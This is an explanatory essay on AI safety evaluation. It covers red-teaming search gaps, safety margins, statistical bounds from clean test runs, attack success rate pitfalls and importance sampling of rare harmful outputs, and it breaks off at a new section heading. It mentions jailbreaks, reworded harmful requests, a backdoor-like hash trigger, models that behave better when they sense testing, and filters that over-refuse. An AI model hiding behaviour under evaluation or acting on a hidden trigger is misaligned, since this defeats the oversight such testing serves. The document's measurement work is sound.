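# Estimating the gap between the worst failure red-teaming finds and the worst that could happen

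## What the gap is and how a safety margin is stated

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make an AI system fail. The red team is the people who do this, or the programs they run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who look for vulnerabilities, limitations and openings for misuse. The main advantage of red-teaming over a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is that the team can tailor its inputs to the system it is testing. Some teams write every prompt by hand. Others automate much of the work, which, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), blurs the line between red-teaming and benchmarking.

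The worst found failure is the most serious failure that a red team finds. Whoever decides whether to release the system needs to know the true worst case, which is the most serious failure that any input within the threat model could produce. A threat model is a statement of who might cause a failure and with what access, skill and effort.

The worst failure a red team finds is only a lower bound on the true worst case, because finding it does not rule out a worse one. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) make this point about every test that works by trying inputs in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. A longer search does not remove the problem, because a team can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different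 strings of just 20 tokens, far more than there are particles in the known universe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the outcome can also change significantly with the team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) gives a formal version of the same idea, with measurements, for image classifiers. An attacker tries to fool the classifier by changing a picture's pixels very slightly. The true adversarial risk, L, is the highest loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier is) that any allowed change to a picture could cause, averaged over all pictures. The figure researchers can compute is L̂, the average loss caused by the changes that one particular attack program finds. L̂ cannot exceed L, because no program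 can find a change more damaging than the worst one allowed. The paper calls the difference, L − L̂, the model's obscurity to that attack.

They then ran stronger attacks on defences that other researchers had published. One defence had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but fell below 10% under the stronger attack. Another, tested on the same image set, had originally kept only 47%, and the stronger attack showed only that its true accuracy was below that figure. The defence with the better original result therefore turned out to be much weaker. The new figures are also upper bounds on accuracy, because a different attack might lower them further.

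### The gap and the margin

Suppose a developer rates failures for severity on a scale from 0 to 100. The harm threshold is the level at which a failure counts as serious harm. The observed margin is the distance from the worst found failure up to the harm threshold. The search gap is the distance from the worst found failure up to the true worst case. Subtracting one from the other gives

harm threshold − true worst case = observed margin − search gap

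and the system stays below the threshold only if the margin is larger than the gap.

Suppose the red team's worst finding rates 40 and the harm threshold is 70, so the observed margin is 30. If the search gap is 20, the true worst case is 60, which is 10 points below the threshold. If the gap is 35, the true worst case is 75, and the system can cause serious harm even though every failure in the test was well short of it. The developer knows the 40 and the 70 but not the gap, and doesn't need its exact value, only an upper limit that they have good reason to believe. In this case, any such limit below 30 would be enough to conclude that the true worst case is below the threshold.

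A wide observed margin is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose the developer trains the model until the failure at 40 no longer appears and the worst remaining finding rates 25. The margin has grown from 30 to 45. But if the training removed only that one failure, and a better search could still find one at 75, the gap has grown from 35 to 50 and the system is no safer in the worst case. Uesato and colleagues explain that a good score can mean either that the model has few failures left or that its failures have become hard for this particular attack to find. The margin alone cannot show which is true.

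A safety margin is the smallest observed margin that a developer decides to accept before release, set to allow for the gap. Che and colleagues point to construction, where engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load of their intended use. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to meet obligations under the EU's AI Act, now includes a version of this rule. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) dates the final text to July 2025. The Code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which at that time meant models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

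Measure 4.1 of the chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers who sign the Code to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, the source of the risk and the safeguards. The Code's example of uncertainty in the assessment is tests that fail to draw out everything the model can do, which is the search gap. The other two can change the true worst case after the red team has finished, because the model may gain capabilities or someone may get around the safeguards. Measure 7.2 requires developers to describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office. Measure 4.1 sets no figure or unit for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

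### Where the gap comes from

One source of the gap is that real use involves many more inputs than any test, so a failure too rare to appear in the test can still appear in use. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, built to stop a story-writing model from adding injuries to its stories. The paper compares the few tens of thousands of outputs that paid reviewers might examine closely during training with the hundreds of millions that a system might produce in use. A failure that occurs once in ten million outputs would probably never appear among the reviewed outputs but would appear dozens of times in use.

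Such a failure can also have a trigger that nobody would guess. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the interviewer Daniel Filan quotes the paper's example of a model that misbehaves only when a hash of its input, a scrambled fingerprint of the text, begins with 80 zeros in binary. That number seems too high, since only about one input in 10^24 would qualify and no service handles close to that many. The example works with 30 zeros, because about one input in a billion would then trigger the failure. A test of 100,000 inputs would almost certainly miss it, but in a service that handles a billion inputs a day, the failure would occur about once a day.

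The second source is the strength of outside attackers, who may have more skill, time or access than the testers had. Che and colleagues note that when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can alter them as well as choose inputs. Results also differ between attackers using the same tool. Ziegler and colleagues found that their own researchers could produce more blatant failures than the contractors they had hired, partly because the researchers searched in different ways. To address this, the Code of Practice requires testers to be as able as the relevant misusers to draw harmful behaviour out of the model.

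The third source is the setting. A test may leave out conditions that matter, such as the tools a customer connects to the model, how long a session lasts, or other AI systems the model interacts with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that systems which behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in new and more complex ones. Its main example is failures that arise when several AI agents interact, which are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that red teams examine the organisation and the circumstances of use as well as the model. The Code calls for testing that matches the expected context of use, but this helps only as far as the developer can foresee that context.

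More samples help reduce the part of the gap that comes from volume, and better testers help reduce the part that comes from attackers. Neither does much about a condition that nobody thought to include, which seems the hardest of the three sources to quantify.

### Severity, probability and effort

The margin in the example above is in points of severity. Developers can also state a margin as a probability or an amount of effort, depending on the decision they face.

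Severity is a good basis for deciding which topics a system may answer, which tools it can use, and whether it may act without a person's approval. The frequency of the worst conceivable output matters much less if that output is an embarrassing paragraph than if it could help someone make a weapon.

Probability suits decisions about scale, such as how many people may use the system and how many outputs it may produce before a review. A language model samples its words partly at random, so the same input can give a harmless output once and a harmful one the next time. The elicitation probability is the probability that one fixed input produces the harmful behaviour in a single sampled output. Margins between these probabilities are easier to read as ratios. If the developer can tolerate a probability of one in a million, and the worst input in the test has a probability of one in a hundred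 million, the margin is a factor of 100. That margin covers a gap of a factor of 20 but not one of 300. Estimating probabilities this small from a test of modest size is a separate forecasting problem.

Effort is a suitable measure for decisions about deliberate misuse, where a developer may want to know whether likely attackers will give up before they succeed, or how much time there will be to notice an attack and repair the weakness. Here the scale is reversed, so a lower number is worse. If the threat model covers attackers who will spend up to 40 hours, and the red team needed 100 hours to break the system, the margin is 60 hours. The 100 hours are an upper bound on the effort required, since a cleverer attacker might need less. If 30 hours would have been enough, the gap is 70 hours, which exceeds the margin, so attackers covered by the threat model could succeed.

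Multiplying severity by probability can give the same number for a frequent mild failure and a rare serious one. Consider a failure of severity 10 that occurs once in 1,000 outputs and another of severity 100 that occurs once in 10,000. Each adds 0.01 to the average severity per output, but with a harm threshold of 70, only the second causes serious harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research has to bound both the probability and the magnitude of the worst outcomes, because the losses are fat-tailed. A few rare, very large losses can outweigh all the rest, and an average hides them. The paper cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. Nuclear regulators require several independent layers of protection and analyse the uncertainty in the remaining risk, instead of judging a plant by its expected outcome or accepting a single best estimate.

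Effort and probability cannot be converted into each other either, because attackers do not pick inputs at random. In the Redwood project, further training against attacks doubled the time contractors with a search tool needed to fool the filter, from 13 to 26 minutes, but the filter still missed 2 of 2,447 harmful examples in ordinary text. A threat model can connect the two units, but only with estimates of how many attackers there are, how long each will persist, and whether they share what they find. Sharing can matter far more than the other two, because an attack that takes one person 100 hours to discover may take the next person a minute to copy.

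### High-stakes settings and the case for false alarms

A system that refuses every request never causes harm through its answers, so keeping failures below a threshold would be easy if nothing else mattered. Ziegler and colleagues account for this in their definition of a high-stakes setting, which includes both a measure of average performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure. The system must avoid catastrophic failures in use while still performing well on average. They assume that some process, such as careful human review, can recognise a catastrophe during training but costs too much to apply to every output afterwards. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure directly, they propose measuring the failure rate on examples that people built to cause failures, and the difficulty of finding a new failure.

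A common safeguard in such a setting is a filter, a second model that scores how likely each of the first model's outputs is to be harmful. The filter blocks every output that scores above a set value, the classifier threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. This threshold is independent of the harm threshold. A filter can let a harmful output through (a false negative, or miss) or block a harmless one (a false positive, or false alarm). The table gives invented counts for 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, at two settings of the same filter.

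| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful, let through (false negatives) | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless, blocked (false positives) | 99 | 1,980 |
| Harmless, let through | 9,801 | 7,920 |

At the stricter setting, the share of harmful outputs that the filter lets through (the false negative rate) falls from 10% to 1%, while the share of harmless outputs that it blocks (the false positive rate) rises from 1% to 20%. Because harmless outputs are much more common, about 95% of what the stricter filter blocks is harmless. Even so, a strict setting is one way to build in a safety margin, because it also catches harmful outputs that score lower than most of those in the test.

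In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. He had proposed the Redwood project and sat on the laboratory's board, and he disclosed both as possible sources of bias. He reasoned that a single miss may be a catastrophe, and that the system will handle many times more inputs than it was trained on, some of them unfamiliar. The miss rate therefore has to be far lower than machine learning normally aims for. Ziegler, in Filan's interview, speaks of going for "as many nines as we can", where 99.9% reliability is three nines. Christiano thinks false alarms do less harm because most inputs in practice are obviously safe. The filter is then cautious mainly about the small share that looks risky, where caution does little damage. If new kinds of input arrive, a high rate of false alarms means only that the system behaves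 conservatively until its developers retrain it.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the table, the stricter setting prevents 9 misses and adds 1,881 false alarms, or 209 for each miss prevented, so it is worth using if one miss does more damage than 209 needless blocks. That is hard to dispute when the miss is a weapon recipe. The premise that caution on risky-looking inputs does little harm is weaker, because legitimate questions from biologists and security engineers often look risky. For these users, over-refusal (refusing or blocking harmless requests) can remove most of the system's value. The Code of Practice reflects this concern when it calls for methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in biomedicine.

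Redwood's injury filter blocked about a quarter of harmless text with hardly any loss in rated quality, which supports Christiano's view for that task. But a story generator can replace a blocked sentence with another that works as well, while a researcher who needs one particular answer usually has no substitute.

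## How much a test with no failures proves

If a test finds no failures, there is no worst found failure to measure a margin from, but the developer can still use the number of trials to bound the failure rate. Suppose the system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a failure rate of about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a test of n trials would find no failures less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

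After 3,000 trials with no failures, the bound is 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower it to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials with no failures.

The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The paper gives the rule for samples above 30, because in smaller samples it overstates the bound a little (for ten trials with no failures, the exact figure is 26%, not 30%). *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence about medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. The formula accounts only for the number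 of patients, and it holds only if the researchers would have noticed any harm that occurred.

The scope of the bound depends on what counts as a trial. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sample many outputs from one fixed prompt, so they bound only the probability that this prompt elicits a harmful output. A test that tries many prompts once each bounds the average failure rate over the kind of prompt sampled. Neither bound covers the worst prompt that nobody tried. Even for a single prompt, the result holds only for the settings tested, including temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. In one of the paper's examples, the model produced no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0.

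When no sample is harmful, ordinary sampling gives an uninformative lower bound of zero on the probability of a harmful output. Nazeri and colleagues get a better bound by steering the model towards harmful outputs and adding up the probabilities it assigns to those they find. The true probability cannot be below this total, however crude the steering. The method can prove that a rare failure has at least a certain probability, but not that a failure is absent.

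### Weighing a clean result

An upper bound shows which failure rates a test has made implausible, but not how much the test should change anyone's mind about the system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the size of that change by comparing two hypotheses. Either the system is unsafe and fails at rate p, or it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate, rp, where r is a fraction. Her main figures use r = 0.5, so an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one.

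The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. For n clean trials it is

Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n

The developer updates by multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by Λ. Suppose the system has no failures on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and that an unsafe system would fail on 1% of the prompts. An unsafe system would then pass every prompt about 0.5% of the time and an acceptable system about 7.4% of the time, so Λ is roughly 1/14. A developer who began with even odds would now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 7%.

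If an unsafe system fails on only 0.1% of prompts, the same run is much weaker evidence. An unsafe system would pass 59% of the time and an acceptable one 77% of the time, so a developer who started with even odds would still put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 44%.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of prompts needed to reach a target ratio τ:

n = ln τ / ln((1 − p) / (1 − rp))

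The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for r = 0.5, with a column for each failure rate that would make a system unsafe. The row about passing less than 5% of the time leaves out the acceptable system and restates the rule of three.

| What a clean run should achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Be a result that an unsafe system gets less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
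| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold fall in the failure rate requires about ten times as many prompts, whichever standard the developer uses.

Kaur derives the target from how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay an acceptable one needlessly, and from the odds before the test that the system is unsafe. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the odds start even, the clean run has to cut them by a factor of 100. At a failure rate of 1%, that takes 915 prompts. But a developer who starts with odds of ten to one in the system's favour needs only a factor of 10, or 458 prompts, and one who starts at a hundred to one needs no test. The formula doesn't determine whose starting odds to use, and a developer and a regulator may well disagree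 about them.

### The boundary, and what one failure is worth

No laboratory can run an unlimited number of trials. If N is the most it can afford, the lowest failure rate at which a clean run can still reach the target is approximately

ln(1/τ) / ((1 − r) × N)

With 100,000 trials and r = 0.5, the boundary for halving the odds is a failure rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. If an unsafe system fails less often than this, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that the system is unsafe. Cutting the odds by a factor of 100 requires a failure rate above about 9 in 100,000. These rates are not tiny for a widely used product, since 1.4 in 100,000 means 14 failures in a million uses.

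The budget of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and a laboratory that can run ten million would lower the boundary by a factor of 100. Computing time may not be the main obstacle, though, because the formula only holds for independent trials, and generating ten million prompts is much easier than making them differ in ways that matter.

The same boundary also determines whether a clean run or a single failure is stronger evidence. A failure on a single prompt is 1/r times as probable in an unsafe system as in an acceptable one, so with r = 0.5 it is twice as probable, however rare the failure is. The weight of a clean run depends on the failure rate. If an unsafe system would fail often, it would almost certainly fail somewhere in a long test, so a clean run is strong evidence that the system is acceptable. If failures are very rare, both kinds of system would probably pass, so a clean run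 is only weak evidence. The two observations carry equal weight at a rate of about 0.27% for a test of 520 prompts, and at 1.4 in 100,000 for a test of 100,000. The clean run is the stronger evidence only above those rates.

The comparison treats the failure as a trial on its own, but one failure in a run of 520 prompts comes with 519 clean results. If an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts, the whole run still shifts the odds toward the acceptable hypothesis by a factor of about 7. The crossing point also depends heavily on r. If "acceptable" means failing a hundred times less often than an unsafe system, a single failure shifts the odds by a factor of 100, and a clean run of 520 prompts outweighs it only if the unsafe system's failure rate is above about 0.9%.

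More importantly for the worst case, Kaur's two hypotheses are about how often a system fails, not how badly. If the one failure is a working recipe for a weapon, the true worst case is above the harm threshold however many clean trials there are. Clean trials can then only help estimate how often that failure will happen.

### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used evaluation suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to ensure that a system with a 1% failure rate passes no more than 5% of the time. None has the 2,995 needed for a failure rate of 0.1%. A system with that rate would pass StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time, AdvBench 59% of the time, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, 12% of the time. A system with a 0.01% failure rate would pass even SafetyBench 81% of the time. Kaur concludes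 that current benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

A run with no failures on AdvBench still limits the failure rate to at most 0.57%, or one in 174, and a run with no failures on SafetyBench limits it to at most 0.14%. She recommends that laboratories publish this bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

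Developers also use benchmarks to show that a new model is safer than an old one, which takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. In Kaur's simulations, the chance of detecting this improvement ranged from 15% with the smallest suite to 59% with the largest, and was 23% with AdvBench.

Kaur calculated the audit's figures from the number of prompts in each suite and from failure rates she assumed, drawing on published estimates. She did not run the suites on any model. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, uses safe prompts to measure over-refusal, while SafetyBench tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Kaur defends putting them on one scale by pointing out that people cite all of them to support the same kind of claim about release. But the largest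 suite is not designed to draw out harmful answers, so the situation for rare harms is probably worse than her best figures suggest.

### What a red-team campaign adds

Because a red team adapts to the system's answers, it can find a failure that random prompts would hit once in a million tries. Kaur extends the argument to this case by replacing the failure rate per prompt with two probabilities for a whole campaign. One, q1, is the probability that the campaign finds a failure if the system is unsafe. The other, q0, is the probability that it reports one if the system is acceptable. The likelihood ratio for n campaigns that find nothing is

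Λ = ((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n

Her illustrative figures compare two procedures that both find a failure in 90% of unsafe systems. The first also reports a failure in 10% of acceptable systems. If a campaign using it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), and five such campaigns reduce them by a factor of about 59,000. The second procedure reports a failure in 85% of acceptable systems. A campaign that finds nothing then reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five reduce them by a factor of 7.6, which is less than a single campaign with the first procedure.

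The two procedures also differ in how much a successful attack proves. A success with the discriminating procedure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 9. A success with the other raises them by only about 6%, because that procedure breaks nearly every system. A team can have such a high success rate on acceptable systems if it counts trivial failures or scores attacks too generously. The developer's decision depends on the difference between q1 and q0, which can't be inferred from a 90% success rate alone.

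In this version, each trial is a whole campaign. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. To run a second, the laboratory would have to start again with a different person or a fresh run of the program, and share nothing from the earlier attempt. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the evidence look a hundred times larger than it is. Kaur considers this the most likely misuse of her framework.

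The figures of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.85 are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate q1, a laboratory needs a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and has to measure how often the red team finds it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model already established to be acceptable. If the laboratory can only put an upper limit on q0, using that limit gives a conservative estimate of how well the procedure discriminates. A reference model can also lead the laboratory to overestimate this if the system under test, unlike the reference, recognises that it is being tested and behaves better.

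Failures that nobody has thought of pose a deeper problem. A developer can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the red team finds it, but the result may not carry over to other kinds of flaw. For flaws nobody has thought of, q1 is therefore a guess, and so is any estimate of how much a campaign with no failures proves. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive testing could do fundamentally better than benchmarks on rare harms, and says she would move her boundary if someone demonstrated that it does.

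### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Most published red-teaming results are attack success rates. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, this rate is the share of goals that attackers achieve, though it is usually described as the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers also differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. The paper re-examines a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 chat model. An attack that varied the model's sampling settings scored 89%, based on the most harmful of 392 responses to each request. An attack that added an optimised string of characters to each request scored 31%, based on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts will produce at least one harmful response 98% of the time.

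The paper then tested repetition without an attack by sending Llama 2 each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge (the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success) marked at least one response as harmful. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts per request. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from the number of attempts. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts, and a clean result from one attempt per request is much weaker evidence of safety than a clean result from 50.

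A success rate can also be high because the requests are not harmful. The 160 requests included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how paid adult websites work. The researchers judged that answering one of the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. In Kaur's terms, requests like these raise q0, because an acceptable system will answer them too.

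Errors by the judge distort the comparison further. If a share α of a system's responses is truly harmful, the expected success rate is

(share of harmful responses flagged) × α + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two systems that each give harmful responses half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses 24% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful responses is 46%. For the second system, it misses 10% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A judge's error rates also differ between systems in practice. One group of researchers found that their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez,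 Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found that scores from automated red-teaming tools can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge.

Kaur's boundary assumes a fixed scoring rule, but a fixed rule can still be wrong. When a test finds no failures, the dangerous error is a missed one. If the judge misses 40% of failures, 3,000 trials with nothing flagged bound the true failure rate at about 0.17% instead of 0.1%. That difference is modest, and the developer can correct for it. But if the judge always misses one kind of failure, perhaps because recognising it takes specialist knowledge, no number of clean trials can limit how often that kind might occur.

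### When trials are not independent

Test prompts often come in families of variants written from one template. If a system handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the others safely, so the later variants add little evidence. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ measures how strongly results within a family agree. With families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A suite of 520 prompts then carries about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the rule of three bounds the failure rate at roughly 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and, where the effect is large, recommends a statistical model of the families.

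She illustrates the problem with Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that four produced a response worse than a standard refusal. That implies a failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. However, Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

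The prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A benchmark test with no failures places no limit on failures in real use without a further assumption connecting the two. Her sample represents only ordinary users, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers would send.

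Kaur acknowledges that her algebra is elementary, and anyone can check it. The choice of r, the assumed failure rates and the audit deserve more caution. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a security company's laboratory, and no other group appears to have published a reply or repeated the audit.

Even a correct bound on each step of an AI agent's task can leave the overall risk unclear. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task that requires an agent to pass several milestones in order. Evaluators often start the agent just before each milestone and record whether it passes. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, these 40 failures are still consistent with a success rate of about 9% at every milestone.

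How much risk that implies depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which at 9% each happens about 6 times in 100,000. It can then make 169 attempts at milestones before its chance of completing the task could exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and it can make just 10 attempts before its chance could exceed 1%.

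Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that it is not enough for this to hold on average. Suppose a hidden advantage, such as a helpful user, makes every step succeed in one campaign in ten, and every step fails in the other nine. A test of separate steps would find a 10% success rate at each of two milestones, which suggests a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 10%. This difference can't be detected from the test results, because they record each milestone separately.

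## Forecasting rare failures at the scale of real use

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful doesn't show how likely each input was to produce a harmful answer. An input that would produce one once in 500 tries will nearly always pass a single trial, so it usually looks the same as an input that never would. Telling the two apart shows a developer how close the system came to failing, even if nothing failed. The rule of three doesn't use this information, which is partly why it requires so many trials.

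One forecasting method first measures the elicitation probability of each test input, which is the chance that a single output is harmful. It then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the worst-query risk, the highest probability likely to occur among the much larger number of inputs in real use. The difference between this forecast and the highest probability in the test is an estimate of the search gap, measured in terms of probability.

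Such a forecast is still needed even when tests simulate real use more faithfully. OpenAI estimates how common a behaviour will be by running its models on prompts like those of real users, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this method stops giving precise estimates once the behaviour is rare enough.

### Measuring the risk of a single input

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five safety-trained models, without jailbreaks. For each request, they first took one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1.0. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the share of requests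 that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks as safe as Qwen2.5-7B when each model answers a request once, but less safe when each answers it 10,000 times. At 10,000 answers, 74% of requests got at least one harmful answer from Llama, which does not mean that most of its answers were harmful.

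Counting this way also makes the result very sensitive to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The actual error rate was probably lower, because more than about two false flags per 100,000 answers would have pushed Olmo-3-7B's result above 17.9%. But judges make different errors on different models, and Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source of error.

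Repeated sampling is the obvious way to measure an elicitation probability, but rare behaviour requires a very large number of samples. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about a million samples per input, so a test set of 1,000 inputs would require generating and judging about a billion answers.

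Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. The idea is to sample from a version of the model that is more prone to harm, then correct for having done so. For one fixed prompt, let f(x) be the probability that the original model writes the output x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability p is the total probability of all the harmful outputs:

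p = Σ f(x) h(x)

Now let g(x) be the probability that the altered model writes x. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ g(x) × [f(x) / g(x)] × h(x)

The sum is now an average over outputs from the altered model, in which a harmless output counts as zero and a harmful one as its likelihood ratio, f(x)/g(x). To estimate p, the researchers draw k outputs from the altered model, add up the likelihood ratios of the harmful ones and divide by k. They can calculate each ratio exactly because both models assign a probability to every token.

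Suppose the altered model gives 500 answers, 200 of them harmful, and the likelihood ratios of those 200 average 0.00025. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 200 × 0.00025 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the researchers had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

The altered model is the original with its internal activity shifted, without retraining, so that it refuses less often. Harmful answers remain rare if the shift is too small, but if it is too large, the altered model writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, and the estimate depends on a few outputs with large ratios. Angell and colleagues use a tenth of the requests to look for the shift that gives the least noisy estimates, then use that shift for all of them.

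The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for two faults that ordinary questions can bring out, flattery and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed more for flattery, the rarer of the two.

The comparison tests the method only for fairly common failures, because the brute-force figures came from 10,000 samples each. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any true probability from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the researchers left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answer. Some of their estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, are far too low to check this way.

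An importance sampling estimate is also correct only on average over many runs, and a developer usually makes only one. Suppose a prompt has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the altered model writes the first kind often but the second only once in a million. A run of 500 samples will almost always miss the second kind and give about half the true probability of a harmful answer. Roughly one run in 2,000 will include it, and because its likelihood ratio is 100, the estimate from that run will be about 20%. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send prompts and read the answers cannot use it.

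Because each estimate took little compute, Angell and colleagues could check how much the wording of a request matters. They asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, and it did so for 309 of the 313. Rewording changed some estimated probabilities of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate was about 1 in 8 million for the original request and 28% for the worst of its 25 rewordings. The researchers confirmed the pattern on 100 requests by ordinary sampling, with 100 answers to each wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

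Some of the rewordings are not equivalent to the originals. One request asks for help tricking a shop into a refund through a credit-card dispute, while its rewording asks how to proceed legally. Some of the change may therefore come from softer requests. Even so, real users will also phrase things more mildly, and a test with one wording per request could miss the versions most likely to succeed.

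### Extrapolating to the worst of many inputs

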